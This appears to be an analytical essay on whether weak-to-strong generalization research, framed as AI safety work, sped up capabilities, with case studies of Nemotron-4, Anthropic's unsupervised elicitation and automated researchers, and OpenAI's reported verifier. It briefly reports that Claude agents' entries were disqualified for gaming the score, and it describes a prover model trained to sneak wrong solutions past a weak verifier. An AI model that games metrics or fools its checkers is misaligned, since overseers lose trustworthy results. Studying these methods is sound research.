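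They also adapted PGR, the share of the performance gap that the student closes, into a measure called Reasoning Gap Recovered:

RGR = (student − weak teacher) / (same student after reinforcement learning − weak teacher)

The headline result is that students recovered about 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. It comes from the MATH dataset and a student with 7 billion parameters, which scored 60.2% before training and 80.2% after reinforcement learning:

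| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student trained on all its solutions | Student trained on its correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 32.2% | 52.0% (RGR 41%) | 69.2% (RGR 77%) |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | 71.2% (RGR 58%) | 79.0% (RGR 94%) |

The 94% figure depends on having the correct answers, because someone has to remove the teacher's wrong solutions first. With all of the solutions left in, the same pair of models recovered 58%. The filtered method is still useful to a company that wants a cheaper way to train on problems with known answers, but it requires more than a weak supervisor.

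The table also shows a flaw in the metric. Training on the smallest teacher's unfiltered solutions lowered the student's accuracy from 60.2% to 52.0%, yet the RGR was 41%, because the formula measures gains from the teacher's score and leaves out the student's score before training. PGR has the same flaw. A developer who wants the best product needs to know whether training improved the model, so neither score is a safe target without a comparison to the student's original accuracy. The metric probably helped people organise research and compare methods more than it helped anyone build a better system.

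Safety researchers have pursued the metric at least as hard, most visibly in Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers.

### A similar experiment from a different question

*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) comes from Google DeepMind, the best-known laboratory behind any of these papers. It has less to do with the 2023 framing than its subject suggests. Developers often have a model write many solutions to a problem, keep those that reach the correct final answer, and train on them. Bansal and colleagues asked which model should write the solutions if the computing budget is fixed.

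The compute a model uses per word is roughly proportional to its size, so Gemma 2 9B can write three solutions with the compute Gemma 2 27B needs for one. On MATH at the lower compute budget, the smaller model solved 11% more of the problems at least once and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. In a check by hand, the share of its solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning was also 7 percentage points higher.

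The larger model learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. Its accuracy on MATH was 5.8% higher in relative terms at the low budget and 4.3% higher at the high one. On GSM8K, the relative gains were 1.2% and 1.5%. The smaller model's solutions helped more because there were more of them. When both models wrote the same number, the smaller model's solutions were worse training data.

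These experiments relied on true answers to filter the solutions. Without this filtering, over 65% of the Gemma solutions were wrong, and the larger model's data was slightly better than the smaller model's. Filtering with another model as judge cut the wrong share to about 25% but did not restore the smaller model's advantage. With Google's commercial models, by contrast, Gemini 1.5 Flash produced better training data than the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same total price, even without filtering. But the students were smaller Gemma models, so this was ordinary distillation from stronger teachers.

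Bansal and colleagues call training the larger model on the smaller one's solutions "weak-to-strong improvement" and present it as a new paradigm. In discussing related work, they say that the 2023 paper and similar studies are meant to recover what a strong model can already do, whereas their own goal is to enhance it further. Their basic method of sampling and filtering comes from a 2022 method for improving reasoning. They also trained three kinds of model on data from two sources, and anyone testing every combination would train the strong model on the weak model's data. The 2023 paper may have supplied the name and made the result look more interesting, but this experiment could easily have happened without it.

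The framing objection therefore applies to some papers more than others. Yang and colleagues needed the weak-to-strong question, Yuan and colleagues borrowed both the question and the metric for a problem about cost, and Bansal and colleagues mostly needed neither. Yuan's and Bansal's groups also got their best results with correct answers, which a developer with a truly weak supervisor would not have.

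### The announcement and the grants

OpenAI clearly wanted attention for the work. In their December 2023 announcement, Burns and colleagues called it an exciting opportunity for "the ML research community to make progress on alignment", and they released code to make it easy to start experiments. The $10 million grants programme supported graduate students, academics and other researchers working on the alignment of superhuman AI, with particular interest in weak-to-strong generalization.

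The response was large. In a talk posted in February 2024, Burns and Izmailov reported "many thousands" of applications. OpenAI's superalignment team had about 30 people at the time. The recording has about 20,500 views on OpenAI's forum, compared with 12,700 for a later talk on the company's o1 reasoning model.

But an application for an alignment grant is poor evidence of interest in capabilities, and the money would not have paid for much capability research. If a quarter of the $10 million went to weak-to-strong projects, at $100,000 per researcher per year, it paid for 25 researcher-years. If all that work took place in one year, alongside the 2,000 mainstream researchers of the earlier illustration, the share model gives a side effect of about a quarter of a day. The true figure would be lower if some recipients were machine learning students who would have worked on label efficiency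 anyway. One known product of the programme is the 2024 theory of why student models correct their teachers, which proposed no new training method.

Publicity may matter more for people who never needed a grant. Four audience members asked questions after the talk, three of them concerned with safety or oversight. The fourth, who worked on open-source language models at NVIDIA (the maker of Nemotron-4), asked whether adding more weak labels could be another way to scale up training, and whether PGR could then exceed 1. This interest fits the attention objection, but it is a single question from someone who already worked on language models.

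The talk also includes an example of a researcher moving from safety to capabilities. The host introduced Izmailov as a former member of the superalignment team who now worked on reasoning. His experience with weak supervision may have been useful there, though he already listed reasoning among his research interests and might have joined such a team without working on safety first. Researchers who change teams can bring ideas from safety to capabilities without any publicity.

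Burns told the same audience that OpenAI's alignment team had helped develop RLHF in 2017, that RLHF had reached products a few years later, and that the goal was to do the same again, so use in products was part of the plan. ChatGPT's launch shows that publicity can redirect a field, but no shift near that scale is visible for weak-to-strong research.

### Who followed up?

A total citation count would be a poor test of the attention objection because it gives every citation equal weight. Bansal and colleagues cite the 2023 paper in a sentence about related work, while Yang and colleagues base their whole experiment on it. Identifying the purpose of each paper in a defined list of follow-ups is more useful.

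*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) lists seven other papers that appeared at about the same time. Including this one, four of the eight are theoretical. The other four study deception, the effect of a temperature setting, a way of combining several models' outputs, and reasoning (Yang and colleagues). Yuan and colleagues list six follow-up papers, four of which are not among those eight.

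That makes 12 different papers. Yuan and colleagues describe only one of their six as a study of reasoning, again the one by Yang and colleagues. By this count, one of the 12 papers was mainly about improving reasoning, or two had a plain capability use if the method for combining models is included.

Both lists probably understate the share, because researchers tend to cite work that resembles their own and uses the same terms. Neither includes Bansal and colleagues or the paper on learning by teaching. Adding those two and Yuan and colleagues' own paper gives four in 15, or about 27%. This figure overstates the share, since all three additions are papers about reasoning. The sample is too small to settle the question, but it doesn't suggest that capability research dominated the early follow-up.

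Sorting papers into safety or capability research is also uncertain, because one paper can have both aims. A method that helps a weak supervisor train a model to do better at math could also help a person supervise a model with superhuman math ability. Authors also have reasons to mention superhuman AI in an introduction whatever they intend to do with the results, so a stated safety motive is weak evidence of how the results will be used.

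### Mainstream researchers on a safety problem

Attention can also bring people from mainstream machine learning to a safety problem. Somerstep and colleagues are an example. They are statisticians and machine learning researchers at the University of Michigan and IBM, and they start from the problem of aligning AI that experts can no longer check. Their main theoretical result is a warning about plain fine-tuning. In their simplified model, the student ends up with a mixture of its supervisor's behaviour and its own original behaviour, and

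student's error ≥ (1 − w)² × supervisor's squared bias + w² × student's original squared bias

where w is the weight that remains on the original behaviour. If both squared biases are 4 and w is one half, the error is at least 2. No choice of w brings it to zero, since each source is wrong in its own way.

They illustrate this with a model that must answer questions in the style of a pirate. The weak supervisor's answers have the right style but name John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. The strong model correctly names Paul Newman, but not in pirate style. Training it on the weak answers teaches it the style along with the mistakes. Somerstep and colleagues instead put several weak answers in the strong model's prompt and have it answer the training questions again. The new answers combine the pirate style with the strong model's own facts, and they become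 the training data.

The work therefore gives safety researchers a reason to distrust the obvious method and a company a cheap way to teach a model a new style. Somerstep and colleagues also report better mathematical reasoning with the same technique. So this reply only partly answers the attention objection, because a mainstream researcher who comes to weak-to-strong research for its safety problem may still produce something useful for capabilities.

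Somerstep and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues developed a similar refinement method at the same time. The two groups worked on different continents, and both had the method within about eight months of Burns and colleagues' 2023 paper. This suggests that particular methods are easy to replace once the question is public. It doesn't show that the question was equally easy to replace, because both groups took it from that paper.

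## Have these techniques entered the training of frontier models?

At least one large commercial model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, was trained with a technique whose developers credit it to weak-to-strong research. NVIDIA's results don't show that the technique worked better than older ones would have. Anthropic has tried two related methods on Claude Sonnet 4. One did about as well as human labels on average, and the other brought no measurable gain. OpenAI may use something similar, but that claim rests on press reports and guesswork.

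### Four tests for real transfer

A method can turn up in the training of a commercial model without having sped up AI at all. The company may have given a new name to something it already did, or it may have made ten other changes that account for the improvement. Four tests help to rule this out:

- Credit: the developers name weak-to-strong research as the source of the idea.
- Mechanism: a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor and ends up better than that supervisor.
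- Comparison: the developers trained the same model with and without the method, so any difference in results comes from the method.
- No substitute: no older method would have done nearly the same job.

Citations are the weakest test of whether this research has influenced the training of frontier models, because researchers often cite a well-known paper for something they would have done anyway, and companies can use an idea without citing anyone.

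The comparison test guards against the common mistake of crediting a technique with gains that other changes may have caused. Suppose a company uses weak labels for the first time, and its new model scores 80% on a benchmark where its predecessor scored 76%. If pretraining also improved, the four-point gain may have nothing to do with the labels.

The last two tests also supply two inputs to the side-effect formula, the size of the gain and the part of it that other methods don't provide. A method could pass all four tests in an experiment and still have no side effect if the company never uses it in a model it releases or builds on.

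The table gives the results for four cases: NVIDIA's model, Anthropic's two experiments, and the "universal verifier" that OpenAI reportedly uses.

| Case | Credit | Mechanism | Comparison | No substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | Yes | Partly | No | Fails |
| Unsupervised elicitation (2025) | Yes | No weak supervisor | Yes, with mixed results | Mostly fails |
| Automated researchers (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, no clear gain | Unclear |
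| "Universal verifier" (2025) | Only from outsiders | Unknown | No | Unknown |

### Nemotron-4 340B

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a procedure called "Iterative Weak-to-Strong Alignment". The company says the work of Burns and colleagues inspired it. The model has about 340 billion parameters, and NVIDIA trained it on 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The model was competitive with the best open models of its time. It trailed a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on chat and coding tests but did slightly better at following precise instructions.

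NVIDIA had the usual commercial reason to economise on labels, since it found human data slow and expensive to collect. It used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples in post-training. Models generated over 98% of the data for that stage, in rounds that ran alongside pretraining:

1. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, wrote the first training data. NVIDIA used this data to fine-tune an unfinished version of its own model, and the result beat Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct.
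2. The newly fine-tuned model took over from Mixtral as the writer. NVIDIA used its output to fine-tune a later version of the model, which had benefited from more pretraining.
3. NVIDIA continued to generate and refine data in this way through the rest of post-training.

The company concluded that a teacher "does not impose a ceiling on the student model". This is very close to the 2023 paper's main finding, so the case clearly passes the credit test.

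NVIDIA's method works only partly like the 2023 experiment, in which the weak supervisor's mistakes stayed in the training data. NVIDIA removed many such mistakes by scoring the generated conversations with a reward model and discarding those that scored below a threshold. It built the reward model on its own 340-billion-parameter model and trained it on 10,000 examples that people had rated.

NVIDIA also needed pairs of better and worse replies. For maths problems with known answers, it treated the correct reply as the better one. For most other prompts, it first used a language model as the judge and later switched to the reward model. On a test of hard cases, the reward model picked the better reply 87% of the time and the language model 54%, barely better than chance.

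In NVIDIA's procedure, a weak model wrote the first round of data, and a strong model trained on human ratings did much of the judging. Safety researchers worry about the reverse case, where the judge is weaker than the model that writes the answers. The procedure shows little about how to solve that problem, even though it is also called "weak-to-strong."

The NVIDIA case fails the comparison test because both the data and the pretrained model changed between rounds. NVIDIA credits both for the improvement and doesn't separate their effects. To isolate the effect of weak supervision, NVIDIA would have needed to fine-tune the same version of its model separately on data from Mixtral, from a stronger model and from people.

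NVIDIA did track results through the last stages of post-training, but for other techniques. For example, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose from 61.7% to 79.9% over three rounds of a new preference-training method. The method trains the model on how much better one reply is than another, as well as which one is better.

The first round of the procedure was mostly ordinary distillation. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was weaker than NVIDIA's final model, but it could already hold a conversation, which a freshly pretrained model can't do reliably. The teacher was therefore probably ahead of the student at the target task when training began. The student then surpassed the teacher because it had more knowledge.

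From the second round on, the teacher was an earlier version of the student, so the procedure was a form of self-training with a filter. Google's Noisy Student had used the same cycle in 2019, training a larger student and then making it the new teacher, and developers had trained language models on other models' answers since at least 2021. NVIDIA also had a practical reason to choose Mixtral as the first teacher, because it was a strong model with a permissive licence. A company that needed a lot of synthetic data and could legally use Mixtral would probably have done much the same without the 2023 paper.

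The paper may still have made the company more willing to try. A developer who believes a teacher limits its student might pay for more human-written answers, or wait for a better model to write them. An NVIDIA employee had asked Burns and Izmailov about adding more weak labels after their talk earlier that year, so people there were thinking about the question. But a little extra confidence is a much smaller contribution than a new method, and the company would have gained that confidence anyway from a successful trial with Mixtral.

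### Unsupervised elicitation at Anthropic

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) took a more radical approach to saving on labels. They used no supervisor and fine-tuned pretrained models on labels the models had produced themselves. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, included Collin Burns and Jan Leike from the 2023 paper.

Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each possible set D a score:

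U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. For each example, the model receives all the other examples with their labels and assigns a probability to that example's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both labelled "true". The weight α usually starts at 50.

If the labels on four proposed solutions to maths problems match which solutions are correct, the model can detect the pattern and might give each label a probability of 0.9. P(D) is then 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. If the labels are arbitrary, the model might give each one a probability of 0.5, and P(D) falls to about −2.77. The search therefore favours the first set of labels, though nobody has specified that the task is about correctness.

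The count of contradictions is there to prevent a high score for labeling every example "true". Those labels would be easy to predict from one another even if many were wrong.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and adds the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
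3. It looks for contradictions and replaces the labels involved with the consistent combination that scores best.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

The search can revisit examples it has already labelled, so early mistakes needn't be permanent. Accuracy fell only moderately even when all the starting labels were wrong.

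Wen and colleagues tested the method on Meta's Llama models. The table shows test accuracy after fine-tuning on labels from three sources:

| Task | Dataset labels | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels (ICM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
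| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

One human annotator labeled each example in the dataset for the third task, and the test used the majority vote of four. On the fourth task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the model's own labels were far more accurate than theirs.

The result for common misconceptions is less impressive than it looks. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later examined ICM and found that its consistency rule for this dataset groups answers by their true labels. Because the answers in a group must be all true or all false, one obviously false answer can reveal that the others are false too. Fabien Roger worked on both ICM and the later study.

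ICM can't teach a model a concept that isn't already salient to it. Wen and colleagues showed this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. A model instructed only to pick the better poem did no better than chance, because its judgments of quality didn't depend on whether a poem mentioned the sun. A company with unusual requirements for its product would still need people to specify them.

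### The assistant without human labels

The experiment that bears most directly on frontier training used Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues had the pretrained model pick the more helpful, harmless and honest reply in each of 5,000 pairs. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-grade human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant with reinforcement learning, over 250,000 episodes. A production-grade reward model based on Claude Opus 4 graded the results.

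The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. It also learned faster, at 2.5 times the speed on chat.

For a capability externality, the tasks where the method did worse than human labels matter more than its average result. Those tasks included maths and coding, which are among the skills where better training is worth most to a company. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were of higher quality on tasks with clear right answers.

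In tests, a reward model trained on Sonnet 4's own labels for 5,000 pairs beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average, but did worse than one trained on 5,000 human labels. At $10 per label, as in the earlier example, ICM therefore replaced roughly $5,000 to $50,000 of human labeling, which is trivial beside the cost of training a frontier model. The method would be worth more where human labels cost much more or don't exist.

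The advantage over human labels was larger with weaker models. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues about the June 2025 version of the work, describes a similar experiment with models from Anthropic's smaller Haiku line. The reward model trained without human labels was 75.0% accurate, against 72.2% for the human-supervised one. The reward model behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the unsupervised assistant's replies higher than the human-supervised assistant's 60% of the time. Both experimental assistants were still far from the released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of its comparisons with the same human-supervised assistant after much longer training on more data with a better reward model.

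Wen and colleagues expect the balance to shift back once models are broadly better than people at the relevant tasks, which seems reasonable if human labels become the limiting factor. But the results so far give developers of strong models little reason to stop buying labels.

### How ICM does on the four tests

Wen and colleagues explicitly link their approach to the 2023 paper, describing it as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which the weak supervision is ignored. The mechanism is different, however, because the model is self-trained rather than taught by a weaker one.

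This is the best of the four cases on the comparison test. The two assistants started from the same pretrained model, had the same amount of reinforcement learning, and were meant to differ only in the source of their labels. The comparison doesn't show that Anthropic adopted the method for any released model.

ICM does badly on the substitute test. Shrivastava and colleagues compared it with simpler procedures on nearly the same tasks. The most useful of these, consistent bootstrapping, has a model label some examples, removes the contradictions, and puts those labels in the prompt for the next batch. Fine-tuning with this procedure closed 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on true labels. Even prompts whose examples had random labels closed 53% to 93% of the corresponding gap for prompting, apparently because the examples showed the model what kind of task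 it was doing.

The simpler procedure also needed much less computation. ICM must recheck every existing label whenever it adds one, so doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the work. ICM took hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples with the larger Llama model, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce ICM's results from its public code. In one attempt, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

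When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, the accuracy of models trained on true labels rose by about 10 percentage points, while the simpler procedures mostly failed to improve and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues, who did not test ICM at that size, explain the gap by saying that a large set of true labels teaches a model new things, whereas its own labels can only draw out what it already knows. If so, unsupervised elicitation can replace a small set of true labels but is a poor substitute for a large one.

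The version that Wen and colleagues used on Sonnet 4 was even closer to older work than the main algorithm. Production examples are too long to fit together in one prompt, so the team replaced the search with repeated training:

1. The pretrained model labels all the pairs, and the team divides them into several groups.
2. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other groups and then relabels that one.
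3. Where two labels contradict each other, the more confident one decides.
4. The model trains on the new labels, and the cycle starts again.

This is self-training with a rule against contradictions and a precaution against a model memorising its own labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) groups ICM with iterative bootstrapping, for which it cites work from 2013, and classes the whole training process as semi-supervised. A capability team that wanted to train Sonnet 4 on fewer human labels could have assembled something similar from published methods. Other groups were also developing label-free reinforcement learning at about the same time.

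The result on Sonnet 4 could not have come from the older literature. A developer now knows that a few thousand labels from the model can roughly match human labels on chat, and also knows where the model's labels fall short. As with the confidence loss, the new contribution to capabilities lies more in this knowledge than in the algorithm.

### Automated researchers and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with automated researchers fits the 2023 framework much more closely. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised a newer one with 4 billion, and the aim was to raise the PGR. Some of the training data came from HelpSteer2, the set of human ratings that NVIDIA collected for Nemotron-4.

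Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They reached a score of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the two human researchers. Anthropic disqualified some entries for gaming the score.

The researchers then tested the two best methods on tasks that the agents had not used to develop them. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human result. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on coding. Wen and colleagues explain in their longer account of the experiment that the second method relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

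In the production test, Anthropic tried a method on Sonnet 4, using its own training systems and data showing which chat replies people found more helpful. The case passes the credit and mechanism tests, but the gain in the comparison was half a point, which is within the noise.

The significance of this failure depends on which method they tested, and the accounts differ. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method. The longer account describes it as one of the top methods, with a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, when others had reached 0.93 and 0.97. If the longer account is right, the method behind the headline figure may never have had a production test.

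The tested method combines two judgments of each pair of replies, one from the pretrained strong model and one from the weak supervisor. It gets the strong model's judgment by using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. It also estimates how often the weak supervisor is wrong on pairs of a given kind. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each label, and the student trains on these probabilities. The student's predictions improve the estimates for a second round.

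For instance, suppose the strong model gives reply A a 30% chance of being the better one, and the weak supervisor chooses A. On pairs like this, the supervisor chooses A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. The probability that A is better is then

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.43

The method now favors B, which corrects the weak label. But if the strong model gives A a 50% chance, the same sum comes to 0.64, so the method keeps the weak label.

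Wen and colleagues report that the pretrained Sonnet 4 model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, because they had the model choose "A" or "B" in a single token without reasoning first.

The earlier experiment supports that suspicion. The pretrained Sonnet 4 had labelled 5,000 pairs well enough to train a useful reward model, so it could evidently judge which replies were better. But the two experiments may have used different data, and fine-tuning is a stronger way to elicit that ability than asking a single question.

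One failed trial of one method is therefore weak evidence that automated weak-to-strong research can't help frontier models. It more strongly suggests that a high PGR can depend on features of two particular small models and their data, so estimates of capability side effects based on published PGRs will tend to be too high.

The substitute test is harder to apply here than to NVIDIA's procedure or to ICM because the agents produced a variety of methods. The one applied to Sonnet 4 resembles Snorkel, which also estimates how reliable each source of labels is before training on the result. Several others combine familiar techniques, such as starting with the labels in which the supervisor is most confident. When the agents had no assigned starting points, they soon converged on a few familiar directions such as self-training. But Wen and colleagues describe one method as alien. It chooses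 training examples by how well the weak labels match the strong model's internal representation of which examples are alike. None of these methods has shown a gain in production, so their originality matters little to the size of the side effect so far.

Anthropic intends to use weak-to-strong methods if they work, and suggests that better ones could teach its automated researchers to judge progress on vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project. An AI system that plans research well would be useful for much more than alignment, so this work could plausibly speed up AI progress in the future. That effect would be more important than cheaper labels for chat models.

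### OpenAI's "universal verifier"

The fourth case has the largest possible effect and the poorest evidence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, a summary of 2025 reporting by The Information, OpenAI increasingly relied on a "universal verifier" in reinforcement learning. The verifier automatically rates a model's answers, even in subjective tasks such as creative writing. OpenAI also reportedly used it for the model that reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

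If this is accurate, the technique is valuable. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and a reliable verifier for other tasks would extend it to many more.

Some outsiders connected the verifier with a method from OpenAI's safety researchers. In *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model's reasoning easier to check. They had found that training a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to follow. The work came from OpenAI's Superalignment Games team, and Leike and Kirchner were co-authors of both this paper and the weak-to-strong paper.

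In the game, a strong model called the prover writes solutions to school maths problems, and a much weaker one called the verifier judges them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*, the prover alternates between a helpful role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky role, in which it is rewarded for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier learns to catch the tricks while the prover tries new ones, and training ends when the prover can no longer fool the verifier.

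The weak verifier stands in for a human judge. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that text easier for weak models to verify was also easier for people to evaluate. People made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging solutions from a model trained only for correctness.

That research is documented, but the evidence for the universal verifier comes from press reports, and the connection between the two is an inference. A forum user named ProverEstimator asked whether the verifier might resemble a related debate method and noted a similarity to prover-verifier games, but was speculating, with no evident inside knowledge. An earlier Weights & Biases article, *Is OpenAI's o1 architecture hidden in plain sight*, had made a similar guess about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The game is an easy explanation whenever OpenAI's models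 improve at reasoning, because it is public and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real training method.

There are also reasons to doubt the connection. The game is meant to make solutions easy to check, whereas the reported verifier rates how good an answer is. The game's rewards also depend on known correct answers, which exist for school maths problems but not for short stories. And if the universal verifier has more computing power or better tools than the model it grades, it is a stronger supervisor rather than a weaker one.

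The people involved also seem to have been different. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei of OpenAI said the core team for the Olympiad had three members, and his colleague Noam Brown said Wei had been working on "this technique" for a while. None of the three is listed on the six-author prover-verifier paper. This is only weak evidence against a link, because Wei also said the team built on the work of many others at the company, and ideas spread easily between teams in the same building.

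The verifier may simply be a language model that grades answers, which would fit the press reports equally well. NVIDIA had already used a language model and a reward model to grade answers to prompts without an objective answer. If OpenAI's version works much better, the improvement could come from a stronger model, more computing power per judgement or better training data, none of which requires weak-to-strong research.

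### What secrecy hides

OpenAI's documents don't settle whether it has trained its models with these techniques. The GPT-5 system card says that OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and the GPT-5.4 Thinking card uses nearly the same words. That description fits rewards from human ratings, known answers, a weak verifier or a strong one.

The public record is also uneven. NVIDIA released its model and the software that generated its data, so its borrowing is easy to see. Safety teams publish their experiments because they want others to build on them, and Anthropic even published the experiment that produced no gain on Sonnet 4. Capability teams have much less reason to explain what they used, whether it worked or where they got it. The known cases therefore come from developers who chose to disclose them, who may not be the ones who benefited most.

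Technical reports, including those from 2026, are therefore an imperfect place to look for transfer. Citing Burns and colleagues meets only the credit test, as NVIDIA's report shows, and a report may describe the same mechanism without citing them, under another name such as synthetic data or self-improvement. A useful survey would start by establishing, for each developer, which model wrote the training data, which model judged it, how strong each was compared with the student, and whether anyone trained the same student another way.

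Because companies keep their training methods secret, the public evidence could be wrong in either direction, and outsiders could not tell which. A company may have gained a good deal from a safety team's method without disclosing that it used it, in which case the evidence understates the side effect. Or its capability team may have had an equivalent method before the safety team published, in which case the lead time was zero and the published method made no difference, even if the company openly credited it.

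An estimate should therefore allow for hidden use. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a frontier developer secretly relies on a weak-to-strong method with the nine-day side effect from the earlier example. That possibility alone gives an expected side effect of 0.9 days, which is larger than anything the four cases have demonstrated.

Companies could narrow the range without revealing how their methods work. They could disclose whether a released model's training used a method from a safety team, what happened when they trained the model without it, and whether another team had already proposed something equivalent. The last disclosure would be the most useful for assessing the replaceability defence, and companies presumably already have dated internal documents that could support it.

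## How soon would others have found the same methods?

Other researchers would probably have found the methods within weeks or a few months. The evidence comes mostly from the spring of 2025, when at least six papers, most from university groups, presented ways to train language models to reason without true labels. It is much harder to estimate how soon someone else would have asked, as researchers did in 2023, how a weak model can train a stronger one.

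### Six papers in two months

Reinforcement learning for reasoning normally needs an answer key. The model tries a maths problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Label-free reinforcement learning replaces the answer key with a signal from the model itself.

Two of the papers appeared in April 2025. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) grouped a model's answers to each question by meaning and rewarded each answer according to the size of its group. If three answers out of ten meant the same thing, each earned 0.3. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for "test-time reinforcement learning", used a simpler rule in which an answer earned 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

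The other four papers followed in May. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same majority-vote reward and described the TTRL paper as concurrent work. The remaining three rewarded confidence instead of agreement. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, rewarded low entropy, so the model received a higher reward when it concentrated its probability on few options for each next word. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) presents much the same reward. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a related measure called self-certainty, which is zero when the model gives every word in its vocabulary the same probability and rises as its predictions become more definite.

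The table gives the main results for five of the six. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from the MATH dataset.

| Date | Paper | Institutions | Signal | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | Tianjin University, Tencent AI Lab | Agreement in meaning | 30.7% to 48.1% on average over five maths tests (46.8% with true answers) |
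| April 2025 | Zuo and colleagues | Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab | Majority vote | 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 |
| May 2025 | Agarwal and colleagues | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Low entropy | As good as or better than training on 60,000 labelled examples |
| May 2025 | Zhao and colleagues | UC Berkeley, Yale | Self-certainty | 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH-500 (63.6% with true answers) |
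| May 2025 | Shafayat and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon, one independent researcher | Majority vote | Accuracy on three unseen tests roughly doubled at its peak |

Zhao and colleagues also tried training on the majority vote as a comparison. It scored 63.6% on MATH-500, the same as training on the true answers, so a second group had confirmed the central result of the TTRL paper.

Many variants followed. A later survey by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, lists 15 named methods that reward a model for its own confidence or consistency, and all 15 date from 2025. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual method with an answer key.)

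### How a majority vote replaces the answer key

The method of Zuo and colleagues works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem that has no known answer.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the solutions for training. Each earns 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
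4. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model writes new solutions, so the pseudo-label can change as the model improves.

Suppose the model writes only ten solutions. Two give the answer 12, and the other eight each give a different answer. The pseudo-label is 12, so the average reward is 0.2. The two solutions that reached 12 have rewards 0.8 above average and become more likely, while the other eight have rewards 0.2 below average and become less likely.

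If the correct answer is 15, the pseudo-label is wrong, but seven of the ten rewards are still right, because those seven solutions were wrong and earned nothing. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When they began training Alibaba's maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the pseudo-labels were.

The second figure overstates how good the signal is. In the example, a rule that gave every solution 0 would be right nine times out of ten but would teach the model nothing. Both solutions that earn a reward are wrong, so this problem pushes the model towards a mistake. The method depends on enough other problems pushing the model towards correct answers.

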